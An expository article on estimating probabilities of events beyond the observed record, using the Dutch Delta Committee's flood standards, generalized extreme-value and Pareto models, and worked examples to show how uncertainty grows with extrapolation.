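# Estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record, and why such estimates are so uncertain

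## What it means to estimate the probability of something never observed

Extreme-value statistics deals with rare and unusually large events, such as floods, heatwaves and large insurance claims. Often the event of interest has never been recorded. Statisticians then fit a model to the data they have and extrapolate to the unobserved event, as Davison and Huser (2015) describe in *Statistics of Extremes*. The people who ask for such estimates usually have to build something or set money aside, and cannot wait for a longer record.

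The best-known case comes from the Netherlands, where a storm surge on 1 February 1953 broke the sea dikes in the south-west, flooded some 2,000 square kilometres and killed 1,836 people, by the count in the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016). The government asked a committee of experts what to build. The Delta Committee (1962) recommended that the dikes of central Holland withstand a water level with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any one year. In the south-west it accepted a chance of about 1 in 4,000. At Hook of Holland, where the shipping channel from Rotterdam meets the North Sea, it put the 1-in-10,000 level at 5 metres above the Dutch datum (N.A.P., roughly mean sea level at Amsterdam). Its flood record for Hook of Holland ran from 1859 to 1958, and the highest level in that record was 3.85 metres, in 1953.

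A century of measurements thus had to yield an estimate for an event expected once in ten thousand years. Davison (2022) gives a similar example of "bold extrapolation" in *Statistics of Extremes*, a set of lecture slides, where 80 years of data are used to predict a "ten-thousand year event".

In January 2017, Dutch law changed the standard to a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of levee. The probability of flooding depends on the strength of the dike as well as the height of the water. The strictest limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Most of the main defences do not yet comply, and the government's Delta Programme aims to bring them up to standard by 2050. Calculating the probability of flooding still requires probabilities for water levels that nobody has measured.

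### Exceedance probabilities and return levels

The exceedance probability of a level is the probability that a quantity rises above it, usually within one year. The T-year return level is the level that the quantity exceeds with probability 1/T in any one year, if conditions do not change. The Delta Committee's 5 metres is therefore a 10,000-year return level. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, contrast this definition with the colloquial one, an event that happens once in T years, which is easy to misread as a timetable. A dike that stands for 80 years has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.9999^80) of meeting water above its 10,000-year level at least once, and a 55% chance of meeting water above its 100-year level.

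Statisticians call the assumption of unchanging conditions stationarity, meaning that the distribution of the quantity stays the same over time. This assumption is doubtful for sea levels and temperatures, and Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012) remark in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* that the physical meaning of the Dutch return levels is unclear in a nonstationary world.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers the largest values, where observations are few or absent. The same theory applies to the smallest values after a change of sign. The endpoint is the largest value the distribution allows. It may be infinite, as it is for the normal distribution (the bell curve), or a finite number beyond which the probability is zero.

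### What a record gives without a model

The simplest estimate of an exceedance probability is the share of years in which the quantity rose above the level. The Delta Committee counted such years for Hook of Holland and found that in a hundred years the sea rose above 2.91 metres seven times, above 3.00 metres twice and above 3.28 metres once. The committee was fairly confident that the yearly probability for 2.91 metres was near 7 in 100. It was not confident in the count's estimate of 1 in 100 for 3.50 metres, because a true probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in 50 could very well have produced the same single flood. The chance of exactly one exceedance in a century is 37% if the yearly probability is 1 in 100, 30% if it is 1 in 200 and 27% if it is 1 in 50.

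Estimating probabilities by counting past events gives zero for any level above the highest on record, which is plainly wrong. In 1952, this method would have given a probability of zero to a flood of 3.50 metres at Hook of Holland, because the highest water on record there was 3.28 metres, in 1894. Smith and Weissman give a more recent example from Kelowna, British Columbia, where the temperature reached 44.6 °C on 30 June 2021, more than 5 °C above the next highest yearly maximum in a series from 1984 to 2022.

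A record without the event does carry some information, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose that the event has the same probability p in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0

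For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credit it to Hanley. By this rule, 80 years without an event are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 3/80, which is about 1 in 27, or nearly 4%. A dike builder would need 30,000 years without the event to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

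The bound's second weakness, which matters more for design, is that it is the same for every level that was never exceeded. A century at Hook of Holland without water above 5 metres gives an upper bound of 3% a year for 5 metres, and the same 3% for 6 metres and for 20. A dike builder therefore can't use the rule of 3/n to work out how much each extra metre of height reduces the risk of flooding.

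Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution for p, so they give a single estimate even when the event has never occurred. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* reports that different "noninformative" priors, chosen to assume as little as possible, can give conflicting results in this case. After 80 years without an event, a uniform prior gives an average probability of 1 in 82, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 162, so the choice of prior alone changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

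Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information where there are no data, and that any statistical guarantee about such a region needs additional assumptions. Which assumptions to make remains an open question.

### Why a curve for all the data is a poor guide

Fitting a familiar curve to every observation and using it to calculate the far tail can go wrong. Davison shows how by comparing three symmetric curves: the Gaussian; the t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails; and the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. He scales them so that each puts exactly 5% of its probability beyond ±1.96. He then divides the probability that the t and Cauchy curves each put beyond ±y by the Gaussian probability.

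| y | t (20 degrees of freedom) ÷ Gaussian | Cauchy ÷ Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 387 |
| 5 | 58 | 34,247 |
| 6 | 1,589 | 8.3 million |
| 7 | 130,000 | 5.5 billion |

At 2, the three curves agree to within a few per cent. At 5, the Gaussian probability is about 1 in 1.7 million, the t probability is about 1 in 30,000, and the Cauchy probability is about 1 in 50.

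The t column is more worrying than the Cauchy column, although its probabilities differ less from the Gaussian ones, because the t curve is harder to distinguish from the Gaussian. An analyst would seldom mistake the scaled Cauchy curve for the Gaussian, since its peak is about five times as high and even a modest sample would show the difference. The peaks of the t and Gaussian curves differ by only about 5%. Among 80 observations, one would expect 0.2 beyond ±3 under the Gaussian and 0.4 under the t, so most samples would have none in either case. Two analysts could each choose one of these curves and both report a good fit, yet their probabilities would differ by a factor of 58 beyond 5 and by a factor of more than a thousand beyond 6.

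Most observations lie in the middle of the distribution, so they largely determine the fit, even in the tail. Davison adds that the tail may follow a different regime from the rest. Rainfall illustrates how this can happen. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) analyse daily rainfall in Padova from July to September only, partly because rain behaves so differently from season to season. Those months have fewer rainy days, but their episodes of rain can be more extreme. A curve fitted to the whole year would take its shape mainly from the other nine months.

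### Two families of curves for the tail

Extreme-value analysis therefore fits a curve to only the largest observations. Analysts choose those observations in one of two ways, and each way has its own family of curves.

In the first, they divide the record into blocks, usually years, and keep the maximum of each. To these maxima they fit the generalized extreme-value distribution (GEV), the only possible limit for suitably rescaled maxima of large blocks. It gives the probability that a yearly maximum Y is no greater than y:

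P(Y ≤ y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − η)/τ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here η (the location) sets where the distribution lies, τ (the scale, always positive) sets how widely it spreads, and ξ (the shape parameter) sets how fast the tail falls. If the expression in square brackets is negative, it counts as zero. When ξ is zero the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(y − η)/τ] }. Setting the probability equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for y gives the T-year return level:

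y_T = η + (τ/ξ) · { [−log(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

In the second, they fix a high threshold u and keep every observation above it. To the excesses, the amounts by which those observations X exceed u, they fit the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which approximates them when the threshold is high:

P(X − u > x, given that X > u) = [1 + ξx/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ depends on the threshold. The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the GEV, and when ξ is zero the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). If the quantity exceeds the threshold u on average λ times a year, it exceeds the level u + (σ/ξ) · [(λT)^ξ − 1] on average once in T years. For large T, this level is practically the T-year return level.

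Yearly maxima are simpler to use because they avoid most of the problems caused by seasons and by storms that bring several high values in a row. But they waste data, because the second-worst storm of a bad year is left out even if it exceeds the worst of most other years. The Padova series covers 139 summers and so would give 139 maxima, but it contains 3,311 daily totals above 2 millimetres from which to select exceedances. Using exceedances requires choosing a threshold. Belzile and Davison note that a threshold that is too high leaves few observations and large uncertainty, while one that is too low brings in ordinary values that may spoil the extrapolation.

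With either family, the sign of ξ decides what kind of tail the analyst extrapolates:

- If ξ is positive the tail is heavy. Probabilities fall off like a power of the level, and there is no endpoint. Davison gives 0.1 as typical for rainfall, and notes that losses on very risky financial assets may even have a ξ above 1, in which case the distribution has no finite mean.
- If ξ is zero the tail is exponential. It has no endpoint either, but each further step up divides the probability by the same factor.
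- If ξ is negative the tail is short and stops at an endpoint, which is u − σ/ξ for the GPD and η − τ/ξ for the GEV. Davison gives −0.2 as typical for extreme temperatures.

As an invented example of the sizes involved, suppose that the sea exceeds some threshold once a year on average and that σ is 20 centimetres.

| Shape parameter ξ | Level for T = 80 | Level for T = 10,000 | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
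| 0.2 | 140 cm above threshold | 531 cm | none |
| 0 | 88 cm | 184 cm | none |
| −0.2 | 58 cm | 84 cm | 100 cm |

The three tails differ by about 80 centimetres within the range of an 80-year record, but by about four and a half metres at the 10,000-year level.

### Estimation uncertainty and model uncertainty

An extrapolated probability can be wrong for two reasons. Estimation uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's parameters due to limited data, assuming the model is right. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the chosen distribution family, threshold or assumption of stationarity is right. Both are distinct from the natural variability of the sea, which an exceedance probability describes and which would remain even if we knew its distribution exactly.

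The Delta Committee ran into both estimation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Estimation uncertainty arises because the same method gives a different answer when applied to another sample. When the committee replaced the period 1859–1958 with 1853–1952, milder floods took the place of those of 1953 and 1954, and the curve through the data moved. Model uncertainty arose because the committee could extend the curve above 3 metres in many ways, straight or slightly bent, that all joined up acceptably with the observations below. It settled on a "working-line" that put the 5-metre level at about 1 in 10,000 a year. The Mathematical Centre, which the committee had consulted, estimated a somewhat higher level for that probability. It called 5 metres "not entirely unacceptable" as a purely statistical estimate, though on the low side.

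Statisticians have standard tools for the first kind of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. The percentage that actually contain it is called the coverage. The calculation usually assumes that the model is correct. If the family or the threshold is wrong, coverage can fall well below 95%, and the interval itself won't show this. Belzile and Davison observe that analysts often ignore even the uncertainty from their own choice of threshold.

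Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the interval but does not show whether the curve holds beyond the data. The analyst has to assume that regularities in the unobserved part of the tail extend far enough into the observed part for a curve fitted there to be a useful guide. Davison and colleagues call this "an act of faith". They add that estimates in the tail are very imprecise because data are scarce, and that the imprecision can grow steeply with distance beyond the observations.

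## Why uncertainty grows with distance into the tail

The uncertainty in an estimated return level usually grows the further the level lies beyond the data, even when the generalized Pareto distribution describes the tail exactly. This happens because the formula for the level magnifies errors in the parameters more at longer return periods. The amount of magnification can be calculated.

### From errors in the parameters to an error in the level

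Suppose that a record contains k independent exceedances of the threshold, and write m = λT for the number expected in T years, where λ is again the yearly rate. By the GPD formula, the T-year return level lies above the threshold by

x_T = (σ/ξ) · (m^ξ − 1)

The analyst replaces σ and ξ with estimates. The derivatives of x_T show how far a small error in each one shifts the result:

a = ∂x_T/∂σ = (m^ξ − 1)/ξ

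b = ∂x_T/∂ξ = σ · [ m^ξ · log(m)/ξ − (m^ξ − 1)/ξ² ]

The usual estimates are the maximum likelihood ones, the values of σ and ξ under which the observed excesses are most probable. In large samples they scatter around the true values in a roughly normal way, provided that ξ is above −1/2. *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) gives their variances and covariance, using the opposite sign for the shape parameter. In the notation used here they are

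var(σ̂) = 2σ²(1 + ξ)/k

var(ξ̂) = (1 + ξ)²/k

cov(σ̂, ξ̂) = −σ(1 + ξ)/k

The covariance is negative because the data determine the average excess, σ/(1 − ξ), better than they determine either parameter. When the estimate of the shape ξ is too high, the estimate of the scale σ therefore tends to be too low.

The error in the level is approximately a times the error in σ plus b times the error in ξ. Its standard error (SE) follows from the rule for the variance of a sum, a calculation known as the delta method:

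SE(x_T)² ≈ a² · var(σ̂) + b² · var(ξ̂) + 2ab · cov(σ̂, ξ̂)

The case ξ = 0 shows most simply why the shape error dominates the uncertainty at long return periods. The level is then σ · log m, and its derivatives with respect to the scale and shape are a = log m and b = σ(log m)²/2. If log m doubles, the level and the contribution of the scale error both double, but the contribution of the shape error quadruples. When ξ is positive, the level and a grow roughly like m^ξ, while b grows roughly like m^ξ · log m.

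When ξ is negative, both derivatives level off because the return level approaches an endpoint. With 100 exceedances, a scale of 10 and a shape of −0.2, the standard error rises from 3.5 at m = 200 to 8.2 at m = 20,000, and it never exceeds 15.5, the standard error of the endpoint. The standard error therefore grows much faster when the tail is exponential or heavy, or when an analyst cannot distinguish it from such a tail.

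In *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) prove a limit theorem that shows the same growth. The error of the estimated level converges to a normal distribution once it is multiplied by √k and divided by the scale times the integral of v^(ξ−1) · log v from 1 to m. That integral equals b/σ, so for a given k the error grows in proportion to b, the derivative with respect to the shape.

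Their theorem also covers series in which one extreme tends to follow another, as when a storm lasts several days. The variance of the shape estimate is then (1 + ξ)²/k times a factor of at least 1, which measures how strongly the extremes cluster. If that factor is 2, then 100 exceedances give no more precise an estimate of the shape than 50 independent ones would.

### A worked example

An invented tide gauge has 100 exceedances in 50 years, so λ = 2, and the fit gives a scale of 10 centimetres and a shape of 0.1. The formulas above give a standard error of √2.2 = 1.48 cm for the scale and √0.0121 = 0.11 for the shape. Their covariance is −0.11, so their correlation is −0.67.

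For the 10,000-year level, m is 20,000 and m^0.1 is 2.692. The level is (10/0.1) × 1.692 = 169 cm above the threshold. The derivatives are a = 16.9 and b = 974, so

SE² ≈ 16.9² × 2.2 + 974² × 0.0121 − 2 × 16.9 × 974 × 0.11 ≈ 630 + 11,479 − 3,626 = 8,483

and the standard error is 92 cm. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Return period (years) | Level above threshold (cm) | Shift from one SE in the scale (cm) | Shift from one SE in the shape (cm) | Standard error of the level (cm) |
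|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 169 | 25 | 107 | 92 |

Between the 1-year and 10,000-year levels, the estimate grows by a factor of about 24 and its standard error by a factor of about 100. Changing the scale parameter by one standard error shifts the estimate by 15% at every return period, while changing the shape parameter by one standard error shifts it by 4% at 1 year, 32% at 100 years and 63% at 10,000 years. The shape becomes the larger source of error at a return period of about 7 years, well within the record.

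These figures treat the rate of two exceedances a year as known. A count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, which would add an independent error of 1.1 cm to the 1-year level, as much as the other two parameters contribute together. It would add 2.7 cm to the 10,000-year level, where it makes no practical difference.

An analyst could get a much narrower interval by assuming an exponential tail, which fixes the shape at zero. The estimated scale is then the average excess, about 11 cm, and the estimated 10,000-year level is 110 cm, with a standard error of 11 cm and a 95% interval of about 88 to 132 cm. The data give no good reason to reject a shape of zero, which is less than one standard error from the estimate of 0.1. But the interval is narrow only because the analyst has ruled out every other shape, and it excludes the 169 cm estimated from the same data when the shape is free.

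### The same uncertainty as a range of probabilities

A dike builder may want to know how likely the water is to exceed a given height. In the example, the estimated probability of exceeding 169 cm is 1 in 10,000 a year. The 95% interval for the shape is 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.11, or about −0.12 to 0.32. Keeping the scale at 10 cm and varying only the shape across that interval gives the following probabilities.

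| Shape parameter ξ | Yearly probability of exceeding 169 cm |
|---|---|
| −0.12 | zero (the endpoint is below 90 cm) |
| 0 | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 810 |
| 0.32 | about 1 in 170 |

Fixing the scale exaggerates this range, because a higher shape usually comes with a lower scale. For a shape of 0.32, the best-fitting scale is about 8 cm, and the probability falls to about 1 in 310. At the other end of the range, the best-fitting scale rises to about 12 cm, which moves the endpoint to a little over 100 cm and leaves the probability at zero. The 50 years of data are therefore compatible with probabilities from zero to about thirty times the estimate.

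### Why the intervals should be lopsided

The most familiar 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 10,000-year level in the example, it runs from −11 cm to 350 cm. The lower limit is absurd because it puts the 10,000-year level below a threshold that the sea exceeds twice a year. The largest of 100 such excesses would typically be around 60 cm, so the lower part of the interval covers heights that the sea has probably already passed.

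The upper limit is too low because, at long return periods, the return level grows almost exponentially with the shape, so equal errors in the shape produce unequal errors in the level. Raising the shape by one standard error to 0.21, and lowering the scale to 9 cm to match, raises the 10,000-year level by 131 cm to 300 cm. Lowering the shape to −0.01, with a scale of 11 cm, reduces the level by only 65 cm.

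Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, warn that symmetric intervals for such quantities "may be appallingly bad". They recommend intervals based on the profile likelihood, which an analyst calculates as follows:

1. Rewrite the model so that the return level itself is a parameter. For the GPD this means replacing σ with x_T · ξ/(m^ξ − 1).
2. Choose a candidate value for the return level and find the shape that makes the data most probable given that value. Record the logarithm of the likelihood.
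3. Repeat for many candidates, which traces out a curve with its peak at the maximum likelihood estimate.
4. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak. The cutoff is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The curve usually falls steeply on the low side, because a low return level makes the largest observations improbable. It falls slowly on the high side, because a heavier tail can raise the return level greatly while fitting the observations almost as well. The exact curve for the example would depend on the individual excesses, but applying the normal approximation to σ and ξ and taking the lowest and highest return levels among the pairs within the cutoff gives an interval of roughly 70 to 570 cm, compared with −11 to 350 cm for the symmetric interval.

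Profile likelihood intervals also stay consistent when the analyst changes the scale of measurement. For example, the limits for the logarithm of a level are the logarithms of the limits for the level. Symmetric intervals do not have this property, so their limits depend on which scale the analyst chose.

Belzile and Davison use the example of daily rainfall at Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela. Their data run from 1961 to November 1999, just before rain in the surrounding state of Vargas set off landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. They fitted a GPD to the 142 daily totals above 27 mm and estimated the median of the 50-year maximum, which is the total that the wettest day would exceed in half of all 50-year periods. The estimate was 148 mm, with a 95% profile interval of 109 to 247 mm, which extends 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it. On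 15 December 1999 the airport recorded 410 mm. Because the interval is for the median rather than the largest possible total, that reading alone does not refute it.

Small samples add an error that the delta method leaves out. In simulations with 20 to 50 exceedances, Belzile and Davison found that the GPD shape estimate tends to be too low and the scale estimate too high, even when the model is right. The high scale estimate only partly offsets the low shape estimate, so extrapolation far into the tail tends to underestimate extreme events. A more accurate approximation to the likelihood corrects for some of this, and for Maiquetía it raised the interval to 120–261 mm.

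### Heavy tails and how far one can go

For heavy tails there is a simpler estimator that shows directly what limits extrapolation. Suppose that above some high level the probability of exceeding y is proportional to y^(−1/ξ), with ξ positive. The logarithms of the observations, measured from the logarithm of the threshold, then follow an exponential distribution with mean ξ. Hill's estimator of the shape is therefore their average. With Y_(1) the largest observation, Y_(2) the next largest and so on,

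ξ̂ = (1/k) · [log Y_(1) + … + log Y_(k)] − log Y_(k+1)

The Hill estimator's standard error is about ξ/√k, smaller than the (1 + ξ)/√k of the GPD estimate. However, Belzile and Davison note in their review of threshold choice that it works only when the shape parameter ξ is positive.

Weissman proposed in 1978 to extrapolate from the threshold with this estimate. Out of n observations, the k largest exceed Y_(k+1), so the probability of exceeding that level is about k/n. To reach the level with a much smaller exceedance probability p, he multiplied the threshold by a power of the ratio between the two probabilities:

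Q̂(1 − p) = Y_(k+1) · d^ξ̂, where d = k/(np)

The ratio d is the extrapolation factor, and it plays the role of m in the GPD formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting the true value gives

log Q̂ − log Q = (ξ̂ − ξ) · log d + (error in the log of the threshold)

The error in the shape is multiplied by log d, where d measures how far the analyst extrapolates, while the error in the threshold does not depend on d. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) identifies the shape term as dominant when d is large.

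With 100 exceedances and a shape of 0.5, the standard error of the shape is 0.05. At d = 200 (the 100-year level for a gauge with two exceedances a year), the standard error of the log quantile is 0.05 × ln 200 = 0.26, so a 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.7 to the estimate multiplied by 1.7. At d = 20,000, the 10,000-year level, the interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.6 to the estimate multiplied by 2.6.

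The standard error of the log quantile is thus about ξ · log(d)/√k, which must be small for the estimate to be useful. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) shows that, as the sample grows, the relative error of Weissman's estimator shrinks to zero if and only if log d becomes negligible compared with √k. Carl and colleagues impose the same condition in their theorem for the GPD. With 100 exceedances, √k is 10, and at d = 20,000, log d is 9.9, so the theory gives little assurance that an estimate of the 10,000-year level will be accurate.

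Under this model, however, the extra data needed is moderate. Estimating the 10,000-year level with the same relative precision as the 100-year level requires (9.9/5.3)² ≈ 3.5 times as many exceedances, or 175 years of record instead of 50. Such a small increase is enough for a return period a hundred times longer only because the model assumes that one power law holds throughout the tail.

A better estimator would not remove the basic difficulty. *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (2014) derives minimum errors for any estimator of the tail's shape or of an extreme quantile, within a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

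### How slowly the shape estimate settles

Real records are too short to show how much data one needs to estimate the shape well, but a simulation can run for much longer. In *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, Felici, Lucarini and colleagues ran a simplified physical model of the mid-latitude jet stream for 1,000 simulated years at each of 21 settings of the temperature difference between equator and pole. For each run, they recorded the total energy every six hours and fitted a GEV to the yearly maxima.

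The simulated record has no gaps, trends or seasons. The shape parameter ξ is also known to be negative, because the total energy in the model cannot exceed a fixed bound. Felici and colleagues then repeated the fits with shorter series and compared each estimate of ξ with its uncertainty.

| Number of yearly maxima | Median uncertainty of the shape, as a share of its estimate | Largest among the 21 settings |
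|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 600% |
| 100 | 30% | 1,387% |
| 300 | 19% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 21% |

Using twenty times as many maxima reduced the median uncertainty to about a fifth, close to the reduction expected if uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size. The location and scale parameters were much easier to estimate. With 1,000 maxima, their uncertainties were at most 0.1% and 2.5% of the estimates, respectively.

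With 50 maxima, two of the 21 settings gave a positive shape, which is physically impossible. The researchers examined one of these cases closely, and its return-level curve wrongly implied that the energy had no upper bound. The profile likelihood interval for the 100-year level also became very skewed, while the delta-method interval stayed symmetric. Felici and colleagues advise against extrapolating from n yearly maxima to return periods longer than n years, which would rule out most of the uses engineers have for these estimates.

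The formula for the standard error gives similar record lengths. For the invented tide gauge, a 95% interval around a shape estimate of 0.1 excludes zero only if 1.96 × 1.1/√k is below 0.1, which takes about 465 exceedances. At two a year, collecting them would take more than 230 years. A lower threshold would produce exceedances faster, but they might no longer follow the GPD.

### What nobody can learn without an assumption about the tail

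All of these standard errors depend on a model of the tail, but the average probability of a new record can be calculated without one. If n + 1 independent observations come from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the largest. The next observation therefore exceeds the largest of the first n with probability 1/(n + 1) on average. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) derives this result for nonnegative quantities. For 80 yearly maxima, the probability is 1 in 81.

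This is an average over all the records that might have occurred. The probability of exceeding the maximum of one particular record depends on how extreme that maximum is. After 80 observations, this probability lies between about 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 22 for 95% of records, whatever the distribution. An analyst with a single record would like to know where in that range its probability falls.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can learn the total probability of unseen outcomes for every distribution. The paper starts with discrete outcomes, such as words in a language, and defines the missing mass M_n as the total probability of all outcomes that did not appear in n independent draws. Learning it requires only that, for every distribution and every ε and δ above zero, the estimate has a relative error below ε with probability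 above 1 − δ once the sample is large enough. The sample size required may differ between distributions.

Their theorem states that there are a number ε > 0 and a sequence of increasing sample sizes n_1, n_2, … with the following property. For every estimator M̂_n there is a distribution under which, for every j,

P( |M̂_n/M_n − 1| > ε ) > ε, where n = n_j

They prove a parallel theorem for continuous quantities, with a sketch of the proof. Let W_n = 1 − F(max Y_i) be the probability that a new observation exceeds the largest of n, where F is the distribution function. For every estimator Ŵ_n there are a distribution, an ε > 0 and an increasing sequence of sample sizes for which

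P( |Ŵ_n/W_n − 1| > ε ) > ε, where n = n_j

The proof of the discrete theorem constructs pairs of distributions that are hard to tell apart. It starts with a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before. Beyond the first outcomes, it splits each outcome into two neighbouring ones, giving them one quarter and three quarters of the probability, or the reverse. For a suitable sample size, there is some chance that two distributions that split one outcome in opposite ways produce identical samples but have missing masses that differ by a factor of 7/5. Any estimator then gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Repeating the choice of split at ever larger sample sizes yields a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing.

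The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that errors are usually large. The proof uses ε = 1/10,000, a value that Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve, and deliberately irregular distributions. But the theorem applies even to W_n, which concerns the very edge of the data, where extrapolation is shortest, and even when the sample grows without limit.

Some assumptions about the distribution make it possible to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample. If the analyst knows that each outcome is less likely than the one before by some constant factor, estimating that factor is enough. The Good–Turing estimator is the share of observations whose value appears exactly once in the sample, and it works for heavy-tailed discrete distributions without a parametric formula.

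Using the GPD requires a weaker assumption than using a formula for the whole distribution. Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, describe it as an approximation that supposedly improves further into the tail, but whose accuracy is unknown. The departure from the limiting form can bias the estimated shape. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, consider heavy-tailed distributions that differ from an exact power law by a limited amount. They show that if a confidence interval for the shape is to have the right coverage for all of these distributions, its average length must be at least a constant multiple of the worst bias that the departure could cause.

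The size of that worst bias depends on features of the unknown distribution, so the analyst has to supply a value for it. Sasaki and Wang suggest a rule of thumb that allows for a bias of up to 10% of the shape. For a shape of 0.5, the allowance is 0.05. A bias of that size would multiply or divide the estimated quantile by about 1.6 at an extrapolation factor of 20,000. With 100 exceedances, the allowance equals one standard error of Hill's estimator. With 10,000 exceedances, the standard error is a tenth as large, but the allowance is still 0.05.

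## The case for extrapolating with extreme-value theory

Any estimate beyond the data needs an assumption about the tail. The statisticians Anthony Davison, Richard Smith, Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn argue that extrapolation is justified if the analyst bases that assumption on the GEV or the GPD and reports the uncertainty, which they accept is large. Much of the mathematics behind this approach comes from Laurens de Haan.

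### Max-stability and the GEV

The highest water level of a century is the highest of its ten decade maxima. That is true of any quantity, whatever its distribution. Max-stability is a stronger requirement: the century maximum must have a distribution of the same form as the decade maximum, apart from a change of location and scale. If G(y) is the probability that a yearly maximum is no greater than y, the requirement is that for every T there are constants a_T > 0 and b_T with

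G(b_T + a_T · y)^T = G(y)

Most families of curves fail this test. If yearly maxima followed a normal distribution, decade maxima would not. So if one analyst fitted a normal curve to a gauge's yearly maxima and another fitted one to its decade maxima, their models could not both be correct.

The extremal types theorem, which Fisher and Tippett stated in 1928 and Gnedenko later proved more rigorously, connects this requirement to data. Let M_n be the largest of n independent observations from one distribution. If, for some constants a_n and b_n, the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n converges to a limit as n grows, and that limit does not put all its probability on one point, then the limit is a GEV. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, compares this result to the central limit theorem, which gives a normal limit for averages.

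Coles outlines the proof by looking at the maximum of n × k observations in two ways. It is the maximum of one very long series, so after rescaling its distribution is close to the limit G. It is also the largest of k maxima, each from n observations, so after rescaling its distribution is close to G^k. Both distributions describe the same maximum, so G and G^k can differ only in location and scale, which means G is max-stable.

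A few lines of algebra show why only the GEV remains. Let U(t) be the level at which −log G equals 1/t, which for large t is practically the t-year return level. The max-stability equation then becomes

U(tT) = a_T · U(t) + b_T

Multiplying the return period by T thus changes the level by the same linear rule wherever one starts. Multiplying by S and then by T must give the same result as multiplying by ST, so a_ST = a_S · a_T. The only well-behaved functions with this property are powers, so a_T = T^ξ for some number ξ. Now write f(t) = U(t) − U(1) for the height gained between return periods 1 and t. The equation above gives

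f(tT) = T^ξ · f(t) + f(T)

Since t and T can change places, T^ξ · f(t) + f(T) = t^ξ · f(T) + f(t). Rearranging shows that f(t)/(t^ξ − 1) is the same for every t. Calling this constant τ/ξ, and U(1) η, gives

U(t) = η + (τ/ξ) · (t^ξ − 1)

Solving for the probability gives the GEV formula. If ξ is zero, the equation for f reduces to f(tT) = f(t) + f(T), and f is a multiple of the logarithm.

Each tenfold increase in the return period raises the level by 10^ξ times as much as the previous one did, where ξ is the shape. Suppose the level rises by 50 cm between t = 1 and t = 10. With a shape of 0.1, the next three tenfold increases add 63, 79 and 100 cm. With a shape of zero they add 50 cm each, and with a shape of −0.2 they add 32, 20 and 13 cm.

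Coles fitted a GEV to the yearly maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia from 1923 to 1987, and estimated a location η of 3.87 metres, a scale τ of 0.198 and a shape ξ of −0.050. According to Davison's slides, T-year maxima then have a location of η + τ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ, a scale of τT^ξ and the same shape. For Port Pirie, this gives decade maxima a location of 4.30 metres and a scale of 0.176. It gives century maxima a location of 4.68 metres and a scale of 0.157, although the record is shorter than a century.

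### Threshold stability and the GPD

The GPD has a matching property for exceedances. Suppose that the excesses over a threshold u follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ. For a higher threshold v, dividing one GPD probability by another gives

P(X − v > x, given that X > v) = [1 + ξ(v − u + x)/σ]^(−1/ξ) ÷ [1 + ξ(v − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = [1 + ξx/σ_v]^(−1/ξ)

where σ_v = σ + ξ(v − u). The excesses over v again follow a GPD with the same shape, and only the scale has changed. With a scale of 20 cm and a shape of 0.2, raising the threshold by 50 cm raises the scale to 30 cm.

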